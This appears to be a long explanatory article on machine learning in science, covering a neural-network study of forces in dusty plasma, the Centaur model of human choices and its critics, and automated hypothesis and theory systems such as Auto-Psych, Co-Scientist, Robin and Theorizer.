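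The group does have a likely explanation for this result. Close to a particle, its own negative charge dominates. Farther away, the positive wake cancels part of that charge, so the force fades faster than it would without a wake. The fitted λ describes the particle and its wake together, and the wake may vary with the particle's size. The formula also deviates systematically from the network's curves, as expected if it leaves something out. Carstensen, Greiner and Piel had already reported in 2010 that the screening length grows with particle size, so this result was less surprising than the one about charge.

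To check whether the analysis had created both effects, the group simulated 15 particles that obeyed the two textbook assumptions, added tracking errors, and ran the same procedure. It recovered a power of 0.31 for the charge and nearly the same screening length for every pair, between 0.48 and 0.52 mm. The true length was 0.8 mm, but the simulated wakes made the inferred length shorter, as the explanation above predicts. So the method doesn't produce these departures from the textbook assumptions by itself.

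The simulation placed every wake at the same distance below its particle and made the wake's charge a fixed fraction of the particle's, so it did not test wakes that vary with particle size in a more complicated way. If real wakes do, some of that variation could end up in the inferred charges. The authors argue that wakes matter little when particles are very close together, but their fits start at a separation of 0.3 mm, which is not far below the fitted screening lengths.

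### What came from people and what came from the data

The researchers supplied Newton's second law and the division of the forces into three parts. They also assumed that particles act on each other in pairs, along the horizontal line between them, and that drag is proportional to velocity. Epstein's law and the repulsion formula came from earlier physics. The model learned from the data how the force between particles varies with distance, height and size, along with the map of the surrounding forces and each particle's drag.

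This division of labour explains how so little film could be enough, but it also limits what the method can discover. If three particles together exert a force that no pair of them would, the model cannot represent it, and the force would appear only as unexplained error. The high R² suggests that any such force is small in these experiments.

The result is less than a theory. The networks produced curves, and people compared the curves with a formula and found where it failed. Unlike Lemos and colleagues' work on gravity, the study did not use symbolic regression to look for a better formula. The networks did not propose the mechanism either; physicists already knew about ion wakes and had measured non-reciprocal forces in earlier experiments. The model measured those forces in enough detail to show that two convenient assumptions fail, and its result for charge gave theorists something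 to explain.

### Since publication

No independent confirmation or rebuttal of the two findings was known as of early December 2026. The paper won a prize from *PNAS*, the journal that published it, according to Emory News' *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026), but the prize does not independently confirm the findings. The group has released its data and code, so others can repeat the analysis. Testing the claim about charge would require new experiments, preferably at more pressures and in another laboratory's chamber.

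The closest follow-up, from Burton's own laboratory, is *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026). It describes small, orderly clusters of particles that suddenly broke up into a gas-like state and later settled down again, with no outside trigger. In simulations, non-reciprocal forces produced these bursts, while more random noise only made the particles jitter more. This supports the idea that these forces add energy to the dust, but it doesn't test the findings about charge or screening length.

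In *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma*, Howe, Matthews and colleagues (2026) cite the Emory work but take a different approach. They use SINDy, the program that builds an equation from a library of candidate terms, so the result is a formula from the start. So far they have tried it on simulations of two particles with ordinary, reciprocal repulsion. They hope to apply it to real recordings, including some from a dusty-plasma experiment on the International Space Station. There the electric field keeps reversing, so wakes form on both sides of each particle and the forces along the field should be reciprocal again.

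Burton and Nemenman now want to extend their method from a laboratory system of 2,000 particles to the plasma around exploding stars, with funding from the US Department of Energy. Emory News' *Emory receives U.S. Genesis Mission award to speed discovery through AI* (2026) describes their goal as an equivalent of the ideal gas law for more complex systems. The present model's training time grows with the square of the number of particles, so training it on 2,000 of them would take the same desktop computer about five years. Ignoring forces between distant particles would cut that to a couple of weeks. Tracking the particles is a harder problem, because the camera must follow each one without confusing it with another, and nobody can film the individual particles in a supernova.

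## Human choices: a predictive model and automated theory-building

Psychologists who study decisions have nothing like Newton's law of gravitation. They have many small theories, most of them made for one kind of experiment. In a common experiment, participants choose again and again between two slot machines that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. The Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard theory for this task, assumes that people keep an estimate of each machine's value and correct it after every play:

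new estimate = old estimate + α × (payout − old estimate)

The constant α is the speed of learning. If α is 0.5 and both estimates start at 0.5, a payout of 1 raises the estimate for that machine to 0.75. A second formula converts the gap between the two estimates into a probability of choosing each machine, using another constant for how consistently the person picks the machine with the higher estimate. With that constant at 2.5, the person would have a 65 percent chance of playing the same machine again.

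The theory is short and states a mechanism, but it doesn't cover how people remember a list or plan a route, and it gets many individual choices wrong. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because the same person facing the same choice may decide differently on another day. Others may come from something the theory leaves out. Its score alone doesn't show how much of the error a better theory could remove.

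### One network for 160 experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to predict choices in any experiment that people can describe in words. They assembled Psych-101 from 160 earlier experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices, and transcribed the sessions into English. A typical transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw in each round, the key they pressed and the result.

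The group then created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the total. The training penalized only errors in predicting the participants' responses.

For the main test, they trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants and held out the rest. For each choice a held-out participant made, Centaur received the session up to that point and assigned a probability to every possible response. The score is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability Centaur gave to the response the person chose. Lower scores are better, and random guessing between two options scores 0.69. The table also shows three tests on experiments outside Psych-101.

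| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialized theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means the model typically assigned a probability of 64 percent to the person's actual choice, and a score of 0.56 means 57 percent. The gain per choice is modest, but Centaur beat the specialized theories in all but one of the experiments where the group had a theory to compare.

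The comparison favours Centaur in one respect. Each theory had to use a single set of constants for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit the constants to each person. Centaur could adjust to each person using their earlier choices in the session.

The altered tasks differ in how far they depart from the training data. In the "two-step task", participants pick a vehicle that usually takes them to one of two places, then pick someone to trade with there. Psych-101 had a version with spaceships and aliens, which the test replaced with magic carpets and genies. The slot-machine test, called Maggie's farm, had three options. This was a small departure, because Psych-101 had experiments with two machines and with more than three, though none with exactly three. The specialized theory scored close to guessing (which scores 1.10 with three options), at least partly because it had to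 use constants fitted to a two-machine experiment. Logical reasoning was a larger departure, since the group had kept all such studies out of the training data. They had no theory to compare the model with, so the test shows only that fine-tuning helped.

### Hiding parts of the experiment

If Centaur bases its predictions on the task, removing the task description should make those predictions much worse. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur did best. In one version, they deleted the instructions. In another, they deleted everything except the participant's earlier key presses. In a third, they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J, whatever else the text contained.

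Centaur still beat the specialized theories on all four tasks when given no instructions or the misleading ones, and on two when given only the key presses. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, likewise found that it could beat the theories without being given any task. They attribute this to people's choices depending on their previous choices. Someone who has pressed J five times in a row will often press it again, and a model can use this pattern to predict choices without any information about slot machines.

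Centaur did do significantly worse in all three of Liu and Ding's versions than with the full text, so it was using some of what they removed. The misleading instruction is also weaker evidence than it looks. The transcript below it showed a person pressing other keys as well as J, and Binz's group had trained Centaur to predict what people do. Predicting that this person would go on ignoring the order is reasonable. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported the order as "Please choose option A", and described Centaur as continuing to choose correct answers. It was continuing to predict people's choices, right or wrong.)

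Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a much wider test that separates the instructions from the rest of the text. They trained smaller versions of Centaur on Psych-101 and ran eight of them, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained as they removed more of the text.

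| Text given to the model | Advantage over guessing that remains |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 100% |
| Instructions removed | 84% |
| Details of each round also hidden | −12% |
| Little more than past choices | −26% |

When the details were replaced with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than guessing. So these models hardly need the instructions but depend heavily on what the participant saw and what happened next. This makes sense because a transcript usually reveals the task even without its instructions. One of Liu and Ding's transcripts, for instance, still described how leafy each tree was and how many points the participant would have earned by planting it.

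Oh and Gobet also found that choice history was enough in the two sequential tasks Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average across the 27 experiments. Some of the loss may have occurred because text full of placeholders is unlike anything in the training data, but a second test supports the same conclusion. Shuffling the earlier rounds hardly changed the predictions when participants had to pick the odd one out of three objects, a task in which the rounds are independent and their order shouldn't matter. Shuffling did change the predictions when each offer depended on the previous answer.

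### Running Centaur alone

The harshest criticism is that Centaur behaves in ways no person would. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur's developers never tested it severely. The critics gave it a standard memory test, repeating a list of digits. People commonly manage about seven, but Centaur could recall up to 256, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a reprint of a news story from *Science*. In a reaction-time test, a prompt could also get it to give response times of 1 millisecond.

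In *Large-scale models*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, Peters (2025) adds that Centaur predicted people's answers better than a specialized theory for the list lengths in its original evaluation. Outside that range, it either reproduced the whole list or lost all of it. The straight line through Earth and Mars similarly failed for Jupiter.

Predicting the next choice is also easier than producing a whole session. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with two slot machines that swap their odds halfway through. A participant notices after a few plays and changes machines. A program that always predicts the participant's previous choice will be right on almost every trial, because it receives each real choice and is wrong only when the participant switches. If the program played by itself, it would keep repeating its own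 previous choice and never change machines.

Namazova and colleagues made Centaur play alone by feeding its own choices back into the transcript. In some runs it stayed with the bad machine to the end, and in others it alternated as if at random. Llama without the psychology training predicted choices less well but changed machines more convincingly. The comparison was with a simulated Rescorla–Wagner learner, not real people. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where participants must infer a sorting rule that changes without warning, Centaur kept using the old rule far more often than people do. This test was outside Centaur's training data. A specialized theory also predicted the next choice better than Centaur did.

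The results for a third task, the horizon task, appear to conflict with the original paper. In this task, people explore the less familiar machine more when they have six plays left than when they have one. Namazova and colleagues found no such effect when Centaur played alone. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur, also playing alone, earned about as much as people (54.1 points on average against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Binz and colleagues looked at average earnings and a fitted measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how the share of best choices changed from play to play. That pattern can differ even when average earnings are similar.

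Namazova and colleagues accept that Centaur is a black box, and think a simulated participant could be as useful as AlphaFold if it behaved like a person. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, make the more basic objection that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind because it proposes no mechanism. They argue that a real theory must rule things out. No serious theory of memory would allow people to remember long lists better than short ones, but a network like Centaur, if trained on data with that pattern, would fit them just as well.

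The Centaur team had published no direct reply to these experiments as of early December 2026, and did not respond to Live Science before it published. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) contains their nearest answer. It introduces Psych-201, a collection with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. On new tasks from this collection, Centaur predicted people's responses better than the original Llama did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This counts against the charge that Centaur had only memorized patterns from its training experiments, but it doesn't answer the objections about digit lists, playing alone or mechanism.

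The benefit of fine-tuning may depend on model size. Oh and Gobet tested 14 fine-tuned models on 18 experiments from Psych-201, and only three beat the best untuned model in the study. On Psych-101 itself, all 14 beat it, and a model with 0.6 billion weights could match one with 70 billion.

### Programs that write theories

Other researchers have used machine learning to find theories that people can read. In an early success in 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on about 13,000 risky-choice problems, in which participants choose between gambles. According to Oh and Gobet, the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also independently recovered the S-shaped curve of prospect theory, in which each additional dollar won or lost matters less than the one before, and showed that how people value an outcome depends on its context,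 which no theory had formalized. Peterson's team then wrote a readable theory in which people mix simpler ways of valuing money and weighing probabilities, in proportions that depend on the gambles offered.

*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), by Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues, evolves theories much as PySR evolves formulas. A language model writes short programs that predict choices, and the most accurate ones become the basis for new versions. On reward-learning data from people, rats and fruit flies, the resulting programs beat the best theories researchers had written by hand.

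Li Ji-An and colleagues instead used very small networks in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025). A recurrent network carries numbers forward from one trial to the next, and theirs carried only one to four. These networks often predicted individual choices better than the classical theories and as well as much larger networks. When a network carries a single number, a researcher can plot how much that number changes after each outcome against its current value. The Rescorla–Wagner formula gives a straight line on such a plot, since the change is α × (payout − old estimate). A bend in the network's line therefore shows where the learner departs from that theory.

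All three projects fitted theories to data that people had chosen and collected. Auto-Psych, which Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, can also run its own experiments. General-purpose systems such as Google's Co-Scientist propose hypotheses in prose, but Auto-Psych writes each theory as a program that gives a probability for every possible answer. It starts with theories from the literature and repeats this cycle:

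1. It chooses the questions that should best distinguish the current theories.
2. It builds an online experiment and recruits participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.
3. It fits each theory's constants to the answers.
4. A language-model agent, the critic, simulates answers from the best theory and looks for ways in which they differ from the real ones.
5. Another agent, the theorist, writes new theories that might remove those differences, first in words and then in code. The critic and theorist repeat their steps up to five times before the next experiment.

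The researchers first tested whether Auto-Psych could find a theory they already knew. They generated data from a hidden theory, and the system reliably produced something close to it, even when the theory was deliberately strange. In one such theory, people consider a series of coin flips more random the more heads it contains.

They then gave Auto-Psych three real problems. In the first, participants saw two sequences of coin flips and chose the one that looked more random. (To most people, HTTHHHTH looks more random than HTHTHTHT, though a fair coin is equally likely to produce either.) Auto-Psych ran nine experiments with 359 people. In its best theory, each person has an ideal rate of switching between heads and tails, and judges a sequence less random if it departs from that rate or has unequal numbers of heads and tails. The longest streak also affects their judgment. This theory predicted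 the answers much better than the four starting theories did. People rarely chose a sequence of all heads or all tails, whatever the alternative, and the new theory captured this while the best starting theory did not.

The second problem was how listeners work out which object a speaker means. Suppose one face has glasses, another has glasses and a hat, and a speaker says "glasses". Most people pick the face with only glasses, presumably because a speaker who meant the other one would have said "hat". The standard theory describes this as a listener reasoning about a speaker who is reasoning about a listener. Auto-Psych's best theory keeps this reasoning and adds two preferences. Listeners lean toward objects with more features, and when the word fits three or four objects, they favour those with the fewest or most features over those in between.

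The third problem, the number game, used 272,700 existing answers, which Auto-Psych could request in small batches. Participants see some numbers, such as 8, 16 and 32, from an unknown category and judge whether another number belongs to it. Like the older theories, the winning theory assumes that people weigh possible rules, but it also assumes that they learn less from each example than an ideal reasoner would. It also gives some rules, such as "numbers above 50", more weight before any examples are seen.

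The evidence from new data is strongest for the language game. Prystawski and colleagues publicly committed to their method of analysis, then ran another experiment with 1,108 people. Auto-Psych's three runs had each produced a winning theory. Two of these predicted the new answers significantly better than the best starting theory, and the third did about as well. The comparison was demanding because the starting theories included improved ones that Auto-Psych had already derived from 50,587 older answers. The number-game theory passed a test on questions that no run had used. For the coin flips, the final comparison reused the answers from the nine experiments, so that theory still needs a separate test.

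It is harder to judge whether these programs explain much. The coin-flip theory has 17 constants for the whole group and six more for every participant, while the most complex starting theory has seven in total. The language theory also has 17. The researchers removed parts one at a time to see which mattered. Removing the first five parts of the language theory made almost no difference. One of those parts distinguished colour pictures from black-and-white ones, although none of the pictures were black-and-white. After a few removals, though, accuracy fell quickly, and both simplified theories still had more constants than any of their starting theories.

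The coin-flip theory looks closer to a phenomenological law than to a mechanism. It states which features of a sequence affect people's judgments and by how much, but most of it would be compatible with several accounts of how people make those judgments. The language theory, by contrast, proposes a sequence of mental steps. Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that theories like these may fit the data well without satisfying psychologists as explanations.

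### Finding what a theory lacks

A predictor can help with a question the Rescorla–Wagner model's score leaves open, which is whether a theory's repeated errors come from human inconsistency or from something missing in the theory. If a black box predicts the same choices well from the same information, inconsistency can't be the whole explanation. Mayank Agrawal and colleagues introduced a method of looking for such cases, called *scientific regret minimization*, in 2020. Oh and Gobet describe a similar use in the board game four-in-a-row. A network trained on 82.8 million moves exposed systematic failures that the raw data alone had not revealed in a theory of how people plan.

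Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way on an experiment about choosing between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had each given both products a positive or negative rating. The original study had considered three strategies:

- count the positive ratings
- add them up with more weight for better experts
- follow the best expert who rates the products differently

The group first gave the participants' answers to DeepSeek-R1, a language model, and asked for an explanation. One of its suggestions was that people combine two of the strategies, counting the positive ratings and following the best expert only if there is a tie.

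Written as a formula, this rule fit the participants' choices better than any of the three original strategies. It scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, which measures error plus a penalty for each adjustable constant. Lower scores are better, and Centaur scored 72.5, so the choices contained a good deal of structure that the rule did not capture.

The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, the participant chose the product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a better expert. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable experts like product B. The rule predicts B because B has more positive ratings, and it uses the experts' reliability only to break ties.

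Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. In their formulas, the first expert's approval counts 1 under the follow-the-best strategy, and each later expert's counts half as much as the one before. Product A scores 1 under both strategies, while B scores 2 under the counting strategy and 0.375 under follow-the-best. If both strategies have equal weight, B averages 1.19, only slightly more than A's 1, so the model predicts that many people will choose A. With enough weight on follow-the-best, A would score higher than B.

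The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and anyone can read it. It also changed the conclusion about how people choose. People seemed to add up weighted ratings when only the original strategies were compared, but a mixture of two simpler strategies fitted better once the new formula was included.

Centaur located the failures, but the researchers had to work out what the cases had in common and write a better formula. They revised and scored the formula on answers from the same participants, fewer than 100 people, so its score is not a held-out test. A held-out test could use new participants and, ideally, many products like A and B.

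The predictor's accuracy limits how good the method can be. Oh and Gobet argue that models like Centaur can estimate a *noise ceiling*, the best accuracy any model could reach given people's inconsistency. On Psych-101, their eight main models all scored between 0.509 and 0.537 despite large differences in size, as expected near such a ceiling. On new experiments, the scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest models were still the best. A theory that matches a small model on those experiments could still be missing a lot.

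Even on familiar experiments, the estimated ceiling could be too low or too high. The models share a training method, so they may all miss the same regularity, in which case the true ceiling is higher. They can also gain accuracy from habits that a theory of value was never meant to cover. If Centaur predicts choices better than the Rescorla–Wagner model, people may be learning from payouts in a more complicated way, or they may just tend to press the same key again.

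## Language models that propose hypotheses: Co-Scientist, Robin and Theorizer

Auto-Psych, which tests its theories on people it recruits online, had a predecessor called Adam. Adam was a robotic laboratory at Aberystwyth University in Wales that experimented on yeast. King, who led the project, calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by forming hypotheses and testing them physically. It wrote its hypotheses in formal logic, which made them narrow but easy to test. Language models can write hypotheses about almost anything, and testing those hypotheses is now harder than writing them.

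### Adam and the missing yeast genes

Yeast cells make many of the chemicals they need in chains of reactions, and each reaction has its own enzyme. Biologists did not know which genes carry the instructions for some of these enzymes. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how Adam looked for those genes. A typical hypothesis was that a certain gene encodes a certain enzyme. From this and a logical model of yeast's metabolism, Adam deduced that adding a particular nutrient should affect the growth of a strain without the gene.

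The hypotheses were written in logic, so a program could work out which experiments would distinguish them. Suppose yeast needs chemical C to grow, and makes it by turning A into B and then B into C. A particular gene could be responsible for either step. A strain without the gene can't make C. Feeding it C restores its growth under both hypotheses, so that experiment can't distinguish them. Feeding it B restores growth only if the gene is responsible for the first step.

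In 2004 an early version of the system used this kind of reasoning on the reactions that make three amino acids. It chose experiments to minimize the total cost of identifying the genes, as *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* explains. According to *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), the strategy was competitive with human performance. It cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

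Adam's best-known results followed in 2009. For each enzyme without a known gene, it looked up the genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, then searched yeast for similar genes. This produced 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Robot arms grew normal yeast and strains with a gene missing, with and without the relevant nutrients, and a statistical program compared the growth curves. Adam confirmed 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. Biologists tested three of its conclusions by hand, using more direct methods, and got the same results. They also found that the literature already contained good evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses, but this evidence wasn't in Adam's database.

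At least one of Adam's conclusions was unsafe. It proposed that a gene called YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, and experiments with 11 nutrients seemed to confirm this. But the gene also helps control a protein kinase, an enzyme that regulates metabolism, and this could explain the same growth curves. Adam's model of yeast had no way to represent that kind of control, so Adam could not consider the alternative. (The gene may do both jobs.)

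### Co-Scientist's tournament

A language model has no such restriction, since it can write a hypothesis about anything that people have described in words. King warns that it can also produce "plausible but experimentally unsupported hypotheses". Google's Co-Scientist tries to filter these out by making hypotheses compete. Gottweis and Natarajan (2025), in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, introduced the system, and a paper in *Nature* followed in May 2026. It consists of several agents, all running on Google's Gemini model but with different jobs, which Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes:

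1. A researcher states a goal in ordinary language and can add ideas. A supervisor agent divides the work into tasks.
2. The generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses. The proximity agent groups similar ones to help the system cover a wide range.
3. The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.
4. The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, partly through simulated debates.
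5. The evolution agent refines and combines the winners, and the new versions enter the tournament.
6. The meta-review agent draws lessons from the debates for the other agents and writes the final proposal.

Co-Scientist's tournament gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, the system used in chess, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76 percent of the points. The ratings reflect how often the ranking agent ranks a hypothesis above its rivals, and they are not based on experimental results.

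Gottweis and Natarajan checked the ratings on difficult science questions with known answers and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. They also gave Co-Scientist 15 open research problems from seven experts. As it spent more time on them, the ratings of its answers rose above those of other models' answers and the experts' own best guesses, but Co-Scientist's own method produced these ratings. When experts compared the outputs on 11 of the problems, they also preferred Co-Scientist's, though the sample was small.

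Google's partners tested some of the hypotheses in laboratories, with experts guiding the system throughout. For acute myeloid leukaemia, Co-Scientist proposed existing compounds as possible treatments. One of them, KIRA6, reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish at concentrations that Google considers clinically relevant. KIRA6 is therefore a candidate drug, but most candidates at this stage fail. For liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, Co-Scientist proposed drug targets. Researchers at Stanford University tried treatments aimed at these targets on small clusters of human liver tissue, and according to Gottweis and Natarajan, all the treatments reduced signs of scarring.

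### The gene-transfer test

The third test was to propose a mechanism. Viruses that infect bacteria, called phages, carry their DNA in a shell and inject it through a tail that fits only certain bacteria. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, known as cf-PICIs, can make their own shells but not tails. Yet the same cf-PICIs are found in several species of bacteria, and biologists wanted to know how they get there.

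José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had found the answer after years of experiments but had not published it. A cf-PICI can use tails from different phages, and the tail determines which bacteria it can enter. The researchers gave Co-Scientist the question and background information that was already public. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to reach more hosts. Costa said the hypothesis mirrored the group's main result, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025).

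Like the CASP contest for protein structures, the test used an answer that the system could not have looked up. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that they chose this design because validating a new hypothesis can take decades. But the test covered only one question, while a CASP round covers dozens of proteins.

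*Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) credited the system with working out the mechanism independently. Critics replied that it had strong clues. Penadés's group had already published that cf-PICIs take tails from phages, but thought at the time that cf-PICIs could use only the tails of phages infecting the same cell. Later experiments showed that they also pick up loose tails outside cells. Co-Scientist may therefore have found the answer partly by overlooking the supposed restriction that had misled the experts. Penadés agrees that all the pieces had already been published and credits the system with putting them together.

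Combining published findings can be a real discovery. King's example is Don Swanson, who noticed in 1986 that some papers linked fish oil to blood viscosity and others linked blood viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No paper had connected fish oil to Raynaud's, but Swanson put the two links together and proposed fish oil as a treatment. Co-Scientist's hypothesis seems to be a similar discovery, although the step from the earlier papers was shorter and the experts had supplied a well-chosen question.

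Co-Scientist also offered four other hypotheses. According to *ay ay ay ai*, a microbiology blog post, Penadés said that all of them made sense and that the group had begun work on one it had never considered. That hypothesis may turn out to be better evidence of originality than the confirmed one, since nobody knew the answer in advance. Of the five hypotheses, one is confirmed and the other four are undecided.

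### Robin and a drug for the eye

Co-Scientist's work mostly ends with a proposal. Robin, from the San Francisco research organization FutureHouse, also analyses the experimental results and uses them to make new proposals. Of its three agents, Crow writes short literature reviews, Falcon writes long ones, and Finch writes and runs code to analyse data.

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, used the system to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness:

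1. Given the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might contribute to it, each with a laboratory test. A language-model judge compared the proposals in pairs. The winner concerned retinal pigment epithelium (RPE) cells, which engulf and digest waste from the eye's light-sensing cells. A drug that made them engulf more might help.
2. Robin reviewed about 400 papers on this idea and proposed 30 existing drugs. Falcon wrote a report on each, and the judge ranked them.
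3. People tested the top five on RPE cells. (FutureHouse's own announcement gives the number as ten.)
4. Finch analysed the results and found that Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, made the cells engulf more.
5. Robin proposed an experiment to see which genes Y-27632 affects, along with a second set of drugs. People ran the experiment and tested ten of the new drugs. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

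The judging resembles Co-Scientist's tournament. The judge compared 300 of the 435 possible pairs of thirty drugs. A standard statistical model then gave each drug a strength *s* such that drug *i* beats drug *j* with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). A drug with strength 3 would beat one with strength 1 in three out of four comparisons.

Ghareeb and colleagues designed the judge to imitate experts. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice what chance would give. When it saw a pair again, it made the same choice 88 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the experts. But agreement with experts doesn't show that the judge can pick drugs that work. The laboratory tested only five of the first 30 drugs, all from the top of the list, so nobody knows whether the others would have done worse.

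The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain. Finch calculated a 7.5-fold increase in engulfing, while a human analyst calculated a 1.75-fold increase. The analyst also subtracted a background signal, but this was small and the methods were otherwise similar, so the preprint does not explain the gap. Finch's results can vary even between runs on the same data, because it has to choose, for example, which measurements come from healthy single cells. Robin can run Finch ten times and look for a consensus, which reduces random variation but would not remove an error that all the runs share. It is also unclear whether ripasudil is better than Y-27632, because the cells received ripasudil at five times the concentration. Ghareeb and colleagues say that a proper comparison needs more doses and longer exposure.

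The gene experiment gave a clue to how the drug works. Y-27632 tripled the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells, and researchers had already linked a related gene to macular degeneration. But ABCA1 activity may rise whenever cells engulf more, regardless of what makes them do so, and the group has not yet ruled this out. Robin's main output is therefore a candidate drug, with a plausible but incomplete explanation of its mechanism.

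Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, write that people carried out the physical experiments but that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". The preprint shows a larger human role:

- People turned Robin's outlines into laboratory procedures.
- They used fluorescent beads in place of the eye-cell fragments that Robin had suggested, because the beads were available. The test therefore measured how well the cells engulf beads, which may differ from how well they clear real waste.
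- Experts wrote the detailed instructions that Finch needs to give reliable results.
- Robin almost always used its tools in the same order, so the developers replaced its free choice of steps with a fixed sequence.

The idea is also only modestly novel. Scientists had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for other eye diseases, including the wet form of macular degeneration. When the group traced Robin's choice of Y-27632, they found a single earlier paper showing that the drug helps sluggish RPE cells engulf more. Robin connected this with the dry form, which nobody had done before, as far as the group knows. Some people online called the idea obvious in retrospect. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the team replied that they would have struggled to find it without the agents, but that it was not yet a "move 37", a reference to a famously original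 move by the Go program AlphaGo.

The version that *Nature* published in May 2026 added tests on RPE stem cells taken from human tissue and a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily clock. Nobody had given KL001 to people or, to FutureHouse's knowledge, proposed this way of increasing engulfing, so the case for KL001's novelty is stronger than for ripasudil's. Any treatment would still need further preclinical tests and clinical trials, as Nature Asia notes.

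### Theorizer: thousands of laws from the literature

Theorizer, from the Allen Institute for AI, reads papers to produce general statements, whereas Robin read hundreds of papers to find one drug. Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, define a theory as a set of laws, each with the conditions under which it should hold and the evidence for it. A law can be an equation or a sentence such as "A increases B".

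When a user asks for a theory of some subject, Theorizer finds up to 100 relevant papers. It designs a form for recording the important facts, such as what each experiment compared and found. An inexpensive model then fills in one form per paper. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, turns the forms into theories, then criticizes and revises them.

Jansen and colleagues gave Theorizer 100 questions about artificial intelligence and language processing, fields in which most papers are free to download. They asked for accurate laws in one set of instructions and novel laws in another. For comparison, they had GPT-4.1 write theories without the papers. The project used 13,744 papers and produced 2,856 theories, most with one or two laws.

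One of these laws is that students are more engaged by a tutoring program that runs on a language model when it simulates several characters, such as a teacher and classmates, than when it simulates only one. Theorizer added exceptions, for instance that extra characters may not motivate students with social anxiety. The law describes a pattern, and the theory it belongs to suggests that a feeling of social presence is the reason, but doesn't explain in any detail how that feeling would produce more learning.

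The group scored the laws on five criteria. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated four of them from 1 to 10:

- specificity (whether the law makes definite, testable claims)
- empirical support (whether it agrees with existing evidence)
- novelty (whether it adds something that earlier work did not state)
- plausibility (whether there is a reasonable explanation for it)

The fifth, predictive accuracy, required new evidence. Theorizer used nothing published after June 2025, and the group compared its laws with papers from the following six months. For each law, a language model wrote roughly five predictions and described the results that would support or contradict them. It then searched for relevant papers and classified what they reported. A prediction's score is the number of papers that support it divided by the number that support or contradict it.

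| | Accurate laws, from memory | Accurate laws, from papers | Novel laws, from memory | Novel laws, from papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 5.3 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Empirical support | 3.9 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Novelty | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Plausibility | 7.1 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Predictive accuracy | 88% | 90% | 34% | 61% |
| Laws with any relevant later paper | 45% | 51% | 4% | 16% |

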